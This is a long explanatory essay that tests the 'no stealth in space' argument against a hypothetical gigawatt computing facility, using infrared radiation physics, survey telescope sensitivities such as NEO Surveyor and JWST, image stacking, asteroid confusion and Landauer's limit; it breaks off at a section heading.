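# The "no stealth in space" argument and whether large computations could hide their heat

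## The argument that nothing warm can hide in space

Stealth in space means running a spacecraft or an installation without an opponent noticing it. People who imagine war in space often picture submarines, which lie still in the dark and wait. Since the 1990s a loose circle of engineers, game designers and science fiction readers has held that the comparison fails, because every working machine gives off heat and the sky around it is far too cold for that heat to blend in. This is the no-stealth argument. In its usual form it has four premises and a conclusion:

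1. A machine that uses power turns that power into heat.
2. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the heat leaves as radiation. For anything near room temperature that means infrared light.
3. The sky behind the machine is at about 3 K, three degrees above absolute zero. (The exact figure is 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, a faint radiation that fills the whole sky.)
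4. Infrared sensors are sensitive enough to pick out something so much warmer than its background, and they can search the entire sky quickly.
5. Somebody will therefore see the machine.

The first two premises are thermodynamics, with some exceptions. A little energy can leave as a radio beam or as the motion of exhaust, and a machine can also throw warm material overboard. The third holds for empty sky, but the sky also contains stars, dust and sunlit rocks. The fourth is a claim about technology and budgets. A participant in GTOM's Physics Forums thread *How far could we detect a rocket in space?* pointed out that it assumes anyone who regularly launches large spacecraft can also afford to scatter observation satellites through the solar system. Mikkel Haaheim doubts this in the Usenet thread *James S.A. Corey's answer to There Aint No Stealth In Space* (2016). Haaheim argues that voters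 in peacetime would balk at the cost, and that if nothing can hide then the sensors cannot hide either, so an attacker would destroy them in the first minutes of a war.

### Where the argument comes from

Much of the argument took shape on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that came before web forums. In September 1998, Evill (1998) asked in *He who radiates is lost* what space combat would plausibly look like, and whether stealth was worth attempting or infrared would always reveal a ship. A reply posted the same day said the group had debated this five or six months earlier and found stealth worthless except under very special circumstances.

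John Schilling, then in the University of Southern California's aerospace engineering department, calculated that a two-metre telescope in space could detect the space shuttle at launch power from about six billion kilometres, roughly the distance of Pluto. This figure, corrected from 20 billion after a reader caught an error, was the one people kept repeating. Schilling's general point was that space travel takes so much energy that a ship is visible if even a tiny fraction of a percent leaks out in all directions. Hiding it would require an efficiency above 99.999 percent.

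J. Clarke objected in Evill's thread that astronomers, with all their telescopes, had still not found all the asteroids, so a single ship should be harder to find. Schilling answered that asteroid hunting had only ever had a small fraction of what armed forces spend on sensors, and that one might as well judge antisubmarine warfare by how often fishermen stumble across submarines. This is a fair reply about funding, but it is a weaker answer to Clarke's other worry, which was how a sensor would tell the ship from everything else that glows.

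The conclusion spread beyond Usenet faster than the calculations behind it. Barclay's *Detection by IR* (2000) started a thread on a wargamers' mailing list in which Brian Quirt cited the shuttle calculation. Quirt admitted to lacking the mathematics to check it, but there had seemed to be a consensus that its author knew the subject. Another participant signed as "Nyrath", the name Winchell Chung uses online. Chung had started the website Atomic Rockets in the 1990s to give science fiction authors correct rocket science in one place. Its page on detection, which links to a Usenet debate about stealth and infrared, became the standard place to send newcomers. A poster on the message board Straight Dope complained that Atomic Rockets treats the matter as closed, as if stealth in space were on a par with perpetual motion. The page also addresses the obvious objection that a captain could shut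 down the drive and drift quietly, as submarine crews do in old war films. According to the page, the ship would be visible anyway, an answer that MetaFilter's *Applying Nicoll's Law* (2013) reproduces.

The game designer Ken Burnside built the argument into the rules of Attack Vector, a tabletop wargame he published in 2004. An unsigned text about the game on starfrontiers.us, headed "Stealth doesn't work", gives typical values of 200 to 250 K for the hull around any section where people live, a few hundred kilowatts for the heat from that section, and 1,600 K for the radiators, which each shed about 340 megawatts of heat as infrared light. Burnside later expanded the case in an essay, *The Hot Equations*, a finalist for a Hugo Award in 2015. He argues that a ship can't hide by drifting in with cold engines, because its life support and power plant still radiate and observers who saw the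 engine burn already know where to look. Will's Commonplace Book's *About The Hot Equations* (2015) disputes this, arguing that a ship without a crew can hibernate on very little power and that a small decoy with a heater can imitate a large ship.

By then, James Davis Nicoll, a science fiction reviewer, had proposed a law that any online thread about why stealth in space is impossible soon turns into a thread of schemes for achieving it.

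### Why ask about a computer

Most of this debate concerns warships, whose engines are the hardest part to hide. Even the firmest advocates of the no-stealth argument conceded that a ship is harder to detect with its engines off. In the 1998 thread, a poster named Ian, who held that merely running its computers gives a ship away, allowed that one could "just barely" coast in with far less risk of detection from most angles if its engines, main power and nonessential computers were off and its crew was in suspended animation. ToughSF, a blog that set out to answer the no-stealth argument, estimates that a 500-tonne ship of this kind on minimal power must shed 25 to 35 kilowatts of heat, mostly from sunlight absorbed by its hull.

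Unlike a crewed spacecraft, a large computer needs no crew and, once in place, need not move, so it has no exhaust to detect. But it can't avoid producing heat while it runs. Practically all the electricity it draws becomes waste heat, which it must get rid of, and a long computation may run for years. Companies are now designing data centres for orbit, so this case is also less remote than a space battle.

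A popular objection, raised in the opening post of the 2016 thread, is that Atomic Rockets assumes a reactor with 20% efficiency, when some fusion designs might reach 90%. Efficiency matters a good deal for a ship, but for a computer it changes only how much waste heat the generator adds. A plant that supplies 1 gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) of electricity sheds another 4 GW as heat at 20% efficiency and about 0.1 GW at 90%, but in both cases the computer still has to shed the full gigawatt it uses.

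The example from here on is therefore a computing facility that draws 1 GW and cools itself with radiators at 300 K (27 °C). Unless stated otherwise, it is 1 astronomical unit (AU) from the Sun, which is the Earth's distance of about 150 million kilometres. The 1 GW covers the computers but not any power plant. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts, so the computers give off as much heat as about ten million people.

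### The radiation laws

Physicists describe thermal emission by comparison with a blackbody, an ideal surface that absorbs all the light that falls on it and whose own emission depends only on its temperature. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power P that leaves a blackbody of area A at temperature T:

P = σAT⁴, with σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴.

A perfect blackbody at 300 K emits 459 watts per square metre. To shed a gigawatt at that rate, the example facility needs about 2.2 million square metres of radiator if the panels emit from one side, which is a square almost 1.5 kilometres across. Panels that emit from both sides need half that area. The panels have to stand edge-on to the Sun or behind a shade, because direct sunlight at 1 AU delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, three times what each face can emit. Real surfaces also emit less than a perfect blackbody.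 Each radiator in Burnside's game measures 25 by 25 metres and emits from both sides. At 1,600 K, a perfect blackbody of that size would emit 464 megawatts, but the text gives 340.

Premise 3 is strong because the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A surface at 300 K is a hundred times hotter than a 3 K sky, so it emits a hundred million times as much from each square metre. Cooling a hull of fixed size does make it harder to detect. An April 2000 post, GZGL's *Detecting things in the IR*, points out that halving the hull's temperature cuts its brightness by a factor of 16, and a Straight Dope poster adds that this shortens the detection range by a factor of 4. These figures don't apply to a machine with a fixed amount of heat to lose. If the example facility ran its radiators at 150 K, it would need 16 times the area, some 35 square kilometres, and would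 still emit one gigawatt.

Temperature does change the colour of the light. By Wien's law, a blackbody's emission peaks at a wavelength of 2,898 micrometres divided by its temperature in kelvins. The peak is at 9.7 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, for an object at 300 K, 19 micrometres for one at 150 K, 1.8 micrometres for Burnside's 1,600 K radiators, and about a millimetre for the 3 K sky. A sensor therefore has to suit the temperature of its target. It also has to be in space for this search, because the Earth's atmosphere glows at around 10 micrometres, as the GZGL post notes.

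Distance thins the light out. If a source emits power P evenly in all directions, then at distance d the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and each square metre there receives

F = P / (4πd²).

This is the inverse-square law, so doubling the distance cuts the light received to a quarter. For the facility seen from 1 AU away, F is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts per square metre. At that level, a telescope with a mirror of ten square metres would collect about three million infrared photons every second. Whether they stand out depends on background noise, the random variation in the light from the sky, the telescope and the detector.

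A flat panel emits unevenly. It is brightest face-on and dark from the edge, and an observer directly in front of a one-sided panel receives four times the value above. To keep track of direction, physicists use solid angle, the share of the sky that an object or a beam covers, measured in steradians. The whole sky is 4π steradians, or about 12.6. A distant object's solid angle is its area, seen face-on, divided by the square of its distance. From 1 AU, the facility's 2.2 million square metres cover about 10⁻¹⁶ steradians. Seeing it as more than a point at a wavelength of 10 micrometres would take a telescope with an aperture over a kilometre wide. The observer in premise 5 therefore sees a dot with a brightness and a colour, and has to infer the facility's other properties.

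A machine can hide from some directions by radiating its heat in others. If it sends all its heat into a beam of Ω steradians, it is dark outside the beam, but inside the beam it looks 4π/Ω times brighter than it would if it radiated evenly in all directions.

### The proposed ways out

The schemes that Nicoll's law predicts come down to a handful of ideas, and each goes after a different premise.

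Several proposals concern where and when the heat leaves. A directional radiator sends it toward a part of the sky where nobody is looking. One design, from the blog Naval Gazing (2020), beams the heat of a ship's power plant into 0.0001 steradians, less than a thousandth of a percent of the sky. By the formula above, an observer inside that beam would see it about 126,000 times brighter than an even emitter. Wrapping the whole machine in a refrigerated shell is simpler but would not work for long, as a Straight Dope poster explains, because the radiators warm the shell, the refrigerator then works harder, and its extra heat must also be released. A heat sink, a mass of material that absorbs heat by warming, melting or boiling, delays the release of heat; ToughSF suggests using a ship's own propellant. The machine can also discard the warmed material. ToughSF's *The Hydrogen Steamer Stealth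 Spaceship* (2016) proposes a ship that boils off hydrogen instead of radiating, while its outer surface stays at about 22 K.

Tom Breton, in the 1998 thread, suggested reducing the contrast with the sky by spreading the heat thinly over a very large, cool surface, so that it leaves at longer wavelengths. Chris Lawson, in the same thread, suggested that a ship could fire its engine while hidden behind a planet or a star. Will's Commonplace Book notes that a ship in low Earth orbit spends almost half of each orbit behind the Earth as seen from Mars or Ceres. This hides the ship only from observers in one place, and a second sensor elsewhere would still see it.

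The last idea is that something warm could still hide even if all four premises are true. Nicoll (2021), in *Five Strategies for Sneaking Stealthy Space Hijinks Into SF*, lists stories in which the instruments detect everything but the people reading them misunderstand, or in which an invader poses as a refugee. Haaheim makes the same distinction in the 2016 thread between detection, when a sensor registers something, and noticing, when somebody recognises it as important, which is all that military stealth has ever been meant to prevent.

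That matters more for a motionless computer than for a warship under power, because the solar system is full of motionless warm objects. In 1998 Ian insisted that asteroids would not show up in infrared because they were as cold as the space around them. Paul Dietz corrected him, pointing out that asteroids are dark, so they absorb sunlight and must re-emit the energy. Evill puts the temperature of a rock at the Earth's distance from the Sun at around 260 to 270 K, not far below that of the facility's radiators. A dark asteroid about a kilometre across absorbs and re-emits roughly a gigawatt. An observer who measured only total heat could mistake the example facility for such an asteroid.

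## How far away heat can be detected, and what the estimates assume

Solving the inverse-square law for distance gives the range at which a sensor loses sight of a warm machine. If the sensor can pick out light no fainter than F watts per square metre, and the machine radiates power P evenly in all directions, the range is

d = √(P / 4πF).

ToughSF uses this formula and assumes that a realistic sensor reaches F = 10⁻¹⁷ W/m². At that sensitivity the example facility is detectable from 2.8 billion kilometres, or 19 AU, roughly the distance of Uranus from the Sun. With the ideal sensor that ToughSF mentions, at 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ W/m², the range grows to 109 AU. Because the formula takes a square root, a sensor a hundred times less sensitive still has a tenth of the range, so estimates that assume very different telescopes can all give interplanetary distances.

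A second formula also circulates among hobbyists:

d = 13.4 √A T²,

where A is the radiator area that faces the sensor in square metres, T is its temperature in kelvins, and d comes out in kilometres. It looks as if a cooler radiator must be harder to see, but this is the same law with the Stefan-Boltzmann formula substituted for P. The constant treats the radiator as a flat plate turned toward the detector, the model that FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering* uses for large or nearby sources. Because such a plate is four times brighter face-on, 4π becomes π, and √(σ/πF) equals 13.4 kilometres when F is 10⁻¹⁶ W/m². The formula therefore contains a sensor ten times less sensitive than ToughSF's realistic one, and nobody who uses it has to notice.

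For the example facility, with 2.2 million square metres at 300 K, the formula gives a detection range of 12 AU. At 150 K, the facility needs 16 times the area to shed the same heat, so √A quadruples, T² falls to a quarter, and the range is still 12 AU. The range does not depend on temperature as long as the heat to be shed is fixed and the sensor responds to all of it.

Several of ToughSF's published ranges don't follow from its own formulas. For a ship that sheds 300 megawatts, the blog gives a detection range of 32.5 AU with a sensor that can detect 10⁻¹⁷ W/m². The correct range is about 10 AU, and detecting the ship from 32.5 AU would take a sensor ten times more sensitive. The same error affects the range for a drifting ship that sheds 25 to 35 kilowatts, which the blog gives as 44 to 52 million kilometres. It should be 14 to 17 million kilometres.

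A larger mistake understates the detection range. ToughSF's table of tilted radiators lists 294 square metres at 2,086 K as undetectable beyond 1 million kilometres when seen face-on, but the 13.4 formula gives 1 billion kilometres. ToughSF's *Stealth in Space is Possible III* (2016) repeats the error when it claims that the same panels at 208 K are undetectable beyond 10,000 kilometres, where the formula gives 10 million. Someone apparently read kilometres as metres. Ranges a thousand times too short make it look as though a ship could approach its target undetected by cooling or turning its radiators.

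### What a real infrared telescope would see

Real detectors respond to a limited band of wavelengths, so an object's temperature affects how easily they can detect it. One example is NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope for finding asteroids that come near the Earth. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-centimetre telescope whose main channel covers 6 to 10 micrometres, because asteroids at 200 to 300 K glow brightly there. A computer with radiators at 300 K would also glow brightly in that band. The telescope hasn't launched yet. NASA (2026) reported in October that development was continuing and that the sunshade, the largest component, was close to its final form.

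The mission requires a sensitivity of 110 to 280 microjanskys in this channel, depending on the part of the sky. The jansky measures light per unit of frequency; over the whole channel, these limits come to about 2 to 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ W/m². A blackbody at 300 K emits 23% of its power between 6 and 10 micrometres. By the range formula, a 300 K source radiating 230 megawatts evenly in all directions could be detected at 4 to 6 AU in a single three-minute observation. At 150 K, only 1.3% of the power falls in the channel, and the range shrinks to about 1 AU. Cooling the radiators therefore helps against this telescope, though an opponent could build one for longer wavelengths, where the telescope's own heat makes detection harder. According to *The Mid-Infrared Instrument for the James Webb Space Telescope, IX* (2015), heat from Webb's optics and stray light from its sunshield dominate the background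 beyond about 17 micrometres.

At shorter wavelengths the background is natural and, around 10 micrometres, comes mostly from zodiacal dust, fine grains between the planets that the Sun warms. The 3 K sky of the no-stealth argument matters little here because the cosmic microwave background emits practically nothing at 10 micrometres. *Survey Simulations of a New Near-Earth Asteroid Detection System* (2015) identifies the dust as the main natural background between 6 and 10 micrometres and notes that it gets denser toward the Sun. Mainzer and colleagues estimate its brightness at 1,700 to 22,000 nanowatts per square metre per steradian. *How dark the sky* (2022) reports from the first observations of the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) that the sky, rather than the telescope's own heat, limits almost all its work below 12.5 micrometres.

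### Why a bright background does not hide a faint source

A machine can still be detectable when the dust behind it is brighter than the machine, because observers can subtract a steady glow. The background noise remains after subtraction because photons arrive at random. If a detector registers N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N from one exposure to the next.

*Survey Simulations of a New Near-Earth Asteroid Detection System* gives a minimum background of about 300 electrons per second for NEO Surveyor's 6 to 10 micrometre channel. If one pixel receives that much, it accumulates 43,500 electrons in the 145 seconds for which the telescope collects light on each visit, with a random variation of about 210. A source that adds five times that variation, about 1,040 electrons, would pass the mission's detection threshold while being only 2.4% as bright as the background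 in that pixel.

In general, let I be the brightness of the background, Ω the solid angle over which the telescope blurs a point of light, ε the energy of one photon, A the area of the mirror, t the exposure time, and η the share of photons that the instrument registers. A source stands out by a factor s above the noise when its light exceeds

F = s √( I Ω ε / (η A t) ).

For NEO Surveyor in the darkest part of its sky, with s = 5, one pixel for Ω and no losses, this gives 2 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ W/m². The actual requirement is about ten times higher, because a real image spreads over several pixels, the optics lose light and the detector adds noise. This shortens the detection range by a factor of about three.

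Because F appears under another square root in the range formula, range grows only with the fourth root of exposure time, so an observer must look for 16 times as long to double it. Background brightness has an equally weak effect, so a machine seen against dust 16 times brighter is still visible from half as far. Widening the mirror helps more, since doubling its diameter doubles the range if the optics are good enough. The wider mirror gathers four times the light and shrinks the blur to a quarter of its area.

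ToughSF tried to include noise in 2018, in ToughSF's design for a second stealth ship, after concluding that its earlier method was unreliable. The new equation is

D = √( (target radiance × target area × mirror area) / (field of view × background brightness × 10) ).

ToughSF's equation is wrong in several ways. It multiplies the target's light by the mirror's area but doesn't do the same for the background light, although the same mirror collects both, so the answer comes out in square metres. It also requires the target to be ten times brighter than the background, when the target need only exceed the background's variation. And it counts the background from the telescope's entire field of view, when only the light in the small patch around the target's image interferes with detecting it. For the background's brightness, ToughSF uses 10 nanowatts per square metre per steradian, a figure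 for the far-infrared glow from beyond the solar system, but the zodiacal dust is hundreds of times brighter at the wavelengths a warm machine emits.

Together, these errors make the 2018 equation greatly underestimate the detection range. With NEO Surveyor's mirror and field of view, the equation gives a maximum range of about 200,000 kilometres for the example facility, roughly half the distance to the Moon. The mission's own sensitivity figures give 8 to 12 AU for the same panel seen face-on, which is several thousand times farther.

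Exposures can also last longer than the one second ToughSF allows. ToughSF sets this limit on the grounds that ships move too fast for longer exposures, but a telescope can follow a moving target. The Spitzer Space Telescope did this for asteroids, and *NEOSurvey 1* (2016) gives its measured limits for faint moving objects as 2.2 microjanskys after five hours and 1.8 after ten. The square-root rule would predict 1.6 after ten hours, so it begins to fail after several hours but holds roughly for shorter exposures. A computer that stays in a predictable orbit could be observed for hours.

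### Searching the whole sky

All these ranges assume that the telescope is pointed at the target. A player of the space-combat game Children of a Dead Earth, sage (2023), looked for a range equation on Atomic Rockets and found several that disagreed. Many people had adapted the radar equation. The version that sage derived from it depends on the right quantities for a search, since range increases with mirror area and available time and decreases with the amount of sky to be covered. But it uses the thermal noise of a radio receiver, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio grow in proportion to the time spent, when against the infrared sky it grows only as the square root of that time.

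The best-known estimate of search time is Burnside's. The whole sky covers about 41,000 square degrees, and a wide-angle camera captures 100 of them at a time, so with some overlap it needs 480 exposures of 350 megapixels each. At 30 seconds per exposure, the sweep takes four hours. The Korean blog post *우주에서 스텔스는 가능한가 참고자료 및 반박* reproduces the passage from Atomic Rockets and disputes it, arguing that a camera without a large telescope could never gather enough light and that a large telescope could not scan so fast.

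The objection has some force here, because Burnside's exposure time is for a ship's drive of magnitude 12 in visible light. A radiator at 300 K emits almost no visible light, so the search for a computer has to be in the infrared. NEO Surveyor gives an idea of how long that would take. Its field of view covers 12 square degrees, and Mainzer and colleagues expect it to make about 630,000 visits in five years, or one every four minutes. At that rate, a telescope that could point anywhere would need ten days to cover the sky once, and it would take sixty of them to match Burnside's four hours.

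A search for the example facility could go faster than this. From 1 AU away, the facility is 15 to 40 times brighter than NEO Surveyor's limit in the 6 to 10 micrometre channel, so by the square-root rule an exposure of less than a second would be enough. Turning the telescope from field to field would take most of the time.

A single station also has blind spots. *Opportunities in Time-Domain Extragalactic Astrophysics with the NASA Near-Earth Object Camera (NEOCam)* (2019), written about an earlier version of the same mission, describes a telescope that can view a field for 75 days, returning to it every 13 days, and then cannot see it for 215 days. The telescope surveys only a band within 40 degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit. An owner who knew the schedule could exploit these gaps for a while, but a second station on the other side of the Sun would close many of them.

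### Haaheim's objections

In the 2016 thread that morr...@gmail.com started, Mikkel Haaheim criticised the four-hour scan over resolution, motion and traffic. Haaheim calculated that each of Burnside's pixels would cover a square 35 kilometres on a side at 1 AU, and said nobody could measure a ship or its exhaust plume at that resolution. The pixels would actually be much larger. A picture 10 degrees wide with 350 million pixels has about 18,700 along each side, so each pixel spans 1.9 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), or about 1,400 kilometres at 1 AU.

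This strengthens Haaheim's case about measuring the ship, but a telescope with coarse pixels can still detect a ship whose light is bright enough to stand out in the pixels where it lands. NEO Surveyor's pixels are coarser still, each spanning about 2,200 kilometres at 1 AU, and its designers expect it to find asteroids 140 metres across.

The correction weakens the objection about motion. Haaheim noted that a ship moving at 10 kilometres per second travels 144,000 kilometres between sweeps, or more than 4,000 pixels at 35 kilometres per pixel. With the corrected pixel size, it moves about 100 pixels. Haaheim also doubted that an observer could hand over from a wide-angle scanner to a more powerful telescope with a narrow view. But even JWST's narrow mid-infrared camera covers some 80,000 kilometres at 1 AU, so a target located to within a few pixels would fit easily in its field of view.

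Haaheim's best argument is that a ship can store its heat and release it during a 20-minute burn, when a four-hour scan has only a one-in-twelve chance of looking its way. This could work for a ship, at least until its heat store fills up, but a computer that runs for years is present for every sweep. If each sweep independently had only a 10% chance of detecting the computer, 44 sweeps would have a 99% chance of detecting it at least once. Those sweeps would take a week at Burnside's pace and over a year at the pace of the single infrared telescope. The chances are independent only when misses come from bad luck, such as a bright star nearby. If the computer is too faint, repeating the same exposure and examining each one separately does little to improve the odds.

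Replying to Haaheim, a poster named eripe proposed additional stations at the Lagrange points, places where a spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth, so observers could calculate distances by comparing directions. Spending a hundred times as much would also cut the scan to 144 seconds. Haaheim answered that this means putting a hundred times as much equipment in space, and pointed out that the two Voyager probes had cost more than $800 million. The cost is a serious problem for detecting a 20-minute burn, but it hardly matters for finding a stationary computer, because one sweep every ten days is enough.

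Traffic is a harder objection to dismiss. In a solar system full of freighters and colonies, Haaheim expected every scan to return hundreds of warm dots, and two stations would have to agree on which dot was which. eripe answered that lawful ships would carry transponders, radio beacons that announce their position, so observers could concentrate on the dots without one. This works for lawful ships, but asteroids don't carry transponders, so observers would still have to tell them apart from ships without transponders.

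### Adding images along trial orbits

An object too faint to appear in any single image can still appear when many images are added together. If the object moves, adding the images smears it out, so astronomers first shift each image to cancel the motion and then add them, a method called shift-and-stack. When nobody knows the motion, a computer tries many possible motions and looks for one that produces a sharp point.

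In *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources* (2025), Burdanov, de Wit and colleagues tried this on 93.5 hours of images that other astronomers had taken to study the planets of a nearby star. They found 8 known asteroids and 139 new ones, most likely between 10 and 500 metres across and 0.9 to 3 AU away. Their detection limit was about 0.5 microjanskys at 15 micrometres. A telescope with that sensitivity could detect the example facility from roughly 160 AU.

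This is the strongest available evidence for the no-stealth argument's claim about sensors, but JWST's camera sees very little of the sky at once. Its field of view is less than 2 arcminutes on a side, about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. The sky holds more than 40 million such fields, so a complete survey at one hour per field would take nearly 5,000 years. JWST could confirm a suspicion about the facility very quickly, but it would be useless for searching the sky.

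Stacking images over longer periods reveals fainter objects but takes much more computing. Napier, Holman and colleagues (2026), in *heliostack*, combined Hubble images from 15 days in 2003. Over that time, the telescope's motion with the Earth makes an object's path across the sky curve, so they had to test whole orbits instead of straight lines. For one group of distant bodies, in a patch of sky a tenth the size of the full Moon, they tested 1.15 million sets of starting conditions at every point in the patch. They recovered two faint objects already known and discovered two more. Covering the rest of the Kuiper belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, in the same patch would take about 300 times as many starting conditions.

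Faster objects take more computation to search for, which is why astronomers have mostly used the method in the outer solar system. *An Efficient Shift-and-Stack Algorithm Applied to Detection Catalogs* (Stetzler 2025) reduces the computation by stacking lists of marginal detections instead of whole images. In tests, this ran about 30 times faster but lost a quarter of a magnitude of depth, which would shorten the distance at which a warm machine could be detected by about 11%.

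Trying so many paths also produces many accidental matches. In *The Luminosity Function of Ultra-Faint Trans-Neptunian Objects Detected by JWST* (2026), false candidates still outnumbered real ones by more than 100 to 1 after the first rounds of automatic filtering. Astronomers can remove them with further checks, but these checks add work for an observer who lowers the threshold to find a fainter machine.

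Stacking also works on old images, which matters to an owner who wants to hide a computer for years. *A Bright L4 Neptune Trojan Found by Stacking Archival ZTF Images* (2026) reports an object about 29 AU from the Sun that was found in images taken in October 2019. Archived images could likewise reveal the computer later, even if nobody was looking for it while it ran.

### From a dot to a computer

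Detecting heat does not identify its source. Even Burnside concedes that the scan would give only a brightness, a temperature and the fact that something moves against the stars. ToughSF divides the process into four steps. In a "soft detect", a wide-angle sensor registers that something in one direction is warmer than empty space. A "hard detect" establishes where it is and how it moves. The third step is identification, and the fourth is a target lock, which means tracking the object closely enough to shoot at it.

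According to ToughSF, a ship could escape between the first two steps because it might move up to 6.5 million kilometres within a day of the soft detect. But the ship's quiet engine has a thrust of 15 newtons, which would move a 500-tonne ship only about 110 kilometres in a day from where it would have coasted. An observer at 1 AU with Burnside's camera would still find it in the predicted pixel. A computer with no engine running would be even easier to find again.

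Working out an object's orbit takes longer than detecting it. Burdanov and colleagues could follow some of their asteroids for eight hours, and even then very different orbits fitted the data equally well. They used the known asteroids in that part of the sky to estimate distances to within 0.2 or 0.3 AU. Three nights of data on the object in the archival images barely constrained its orbit. Observers therefore need sightings spread over weeks or more, which they will get if a machine runs for years.

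The greater obstacle is that a survey sorts what it finds into categories its designers expected. Haaheim compared this to stealth aircraft, which return a radar echo about as strong as a duck's, so operators or their software tend to ignore it. NEO Surveyor's software will link the dots that move, score them with a machine-learning classifier, and send the results to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, usually within 72 hours. The example facility would very likely be listed as an asteroid.

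The radiators might not pass for an asteroid for long, because asteroids that give off as much heat are about a kilometre across, and few are that large. Mainzer and colleagues estimated that there are about 993 near-Earth asteroids of at least that size, and by 2011 astronomers believed they had found more than 90% of them. Many telescopes would be pointed at a new one in an orbit close to the Earth's. Burdanov and colleagues note that JWST can record how the infrared brightness of asteroids larger than about 300 metres varies as they rotate. The brightness of a bank of radiators that always keeps its edge to the Sun would not vary like that of a rotating asteroid.

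### Splitting the facility

An owner could try to avoid this by dividing the work among many small machines. Companies already plan to distribute computing this way, though not to hide it. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the US communications regulator has authorised up to a million data-centre satellites, each 70 to 75 metres long, in orbits no higher than about 1,000 kilometres.

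If 10,000 satellites share the gigawatt, each sheds 100 kilowatts. Detection range is proportional to the square root of power, so each satellite can be detected from a hundredth as far away as a single source emitting the full gigawatt.

| Sensor | Faintest detectable light | Range for 1 GW | Range for 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor assumed by ToughSF | 10⁻¹⁷ W/m², all wavelengths | 19 AU | 0.19 AU |
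| NEO Surveyor, one visit | 110–280 microjanskys, 6–10 micrometres | 4–6 AU | 0.04–0.06 AU |
| JWST, stacked images | 0.5 microjanskys, 15 micrometres | about 160 AU | about 1.6 AU |

A satellite may benefit more from resembling a common asteroid than from being harder to detect at a distance. One that emits 100 kilowatts of heat resembles an asteroid about 10 metres across, and the population model that Mainzer and colleagues use implies some 40 million near-Earth asteroids of at least that size. They expect NEO Surveyor to discover 200,000 to 300,000 objects of all sizes. Astronomers routinely find new 10-metre asteroids, though rarely kilometre-sized ones, and few would use time on a powerful telescope to examine such a small object.

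However, the satellites have to be far apart. If all 10,000 stay within about 1,400 kilometres of one another, an observer 1 AU away with Burnside's camera sees them in a pixel or two as a single one-gigawatt source, and the owner has gained nothing. If they are spread evenly around the Earth's orbit, neighbours are 94,000 kilometres apart, and some are always close to any observer in that orbit. A sensor that can detect 10⁻¹⁷ W/m² would have about 600 of them within range, and NEO Surveyor would have between 120 and 200. Each might pass for a rock on its own, but hundreds of equally warm objects at equal intervals along one orbit would look artificial. The owner would have to scatter them over irregular orbits, where messages between distant satellites take minutes to arrive, and rely on nobody examining even one of them closely.

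## How much heat a computation has to shed

A warship gives off most of its heat in bursts. If the 300-megawatt ship in ToughSF's example made Haaheim's 20-minute burn, it would release 3.6 × 10¹¹ joules and could then drift and cool. The example facility sheds that much every six minutes. Over five years it sheds 1.6 × 10¹⁷ joules, more than 400,000 times the heat from the burn, so any method of hiding that heat has to keep working for years.

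Most long computations can stop, save their state and resume later, whereas a warship under attack must fire its engine at once. Computations can also run more slowly. Doing the same work on half as many chips takes twice as long at half the power, so the total heat is the same but the machine is fainter.

The facility would also dim with age. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an assessment by a research nonprofit, assumes that about 9% of the chips fail each year and are not replaced, so 38% of the computing capacity is gone after five years. If dead chips draw no power, the heat also falls by 38%, but the detection range shrinks by only 21%.

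### Why efficient computers still give off heat

In *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared*, a paper on searching for extraterrestrial technology, Wright, Zackrisson and Lisse (2019) answer the common objection that a really advanced machine would be too efficient to give off much heat. They say it confuses two meanings of efficiency. An engine's efficiency is the share of its energy that becomes useful work, while a computer's is the number of operations it performs per joule. The answer a computer produces contains practically none of the energy it used. Since the 1960s, the energy computers use per computation has fallen by several orders of magnitude, but their total consumption has risen by several orders of magnitude, and they still turn all of it into waste heat.

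This reply rests only partly on physics. Total consumption rose because people kept finding more for computers to do. An owner with one fixed job and a strong reason to hide could behave differently, and better chips would then reduce the heat the owner had to shed.

But progress of that kind is slow. In *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, Lee (2026) reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it presented in 2021. If that means 70% more work per joule, a thousandfold improvement would take about thirteen such steps, or 65 years at the same pace.

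### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. A simple model of a bit is a box of volume V that holds a single gas particle, with a partition down the middle. The particle stands for 0 when it is on the left and for 1 when it is on the right. Erasing the bit means bringing the particle to the left half without knowing where it started:

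1. Remove the partition, so that the particle can wander through the whole box.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until only the left half remains. When the particle has a volume v to move in, it presses on the piston with pressure kT/v, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
3. Put the partition back. The bit is now 0, whatever it was before.

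The work done by the piston is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The particle's temperature and energy are unchanged, so all of this work has passed into the surroundings as heat. This amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

A second derivation covers every kind of memory. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in, and a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. After erasure the bit is certainly 0, so its entropy is zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T. This minimum comes from discarding information, so it doesn't apply to computers that avoid doing so.

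Because the limit is proportional to temperature, a colder machine can erase bits with less energy. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that takes an estimated five times the limit to flip at −269 °C, or about 4 K, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at 300 K. But an ideal refrigerator moving the heat to radiators at 300 K would multiply it by the same factor of 70, and a real one would multiply it by more, so each flip would still release at least five times the limit at 300 K.

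### How far today's chips are from the limit

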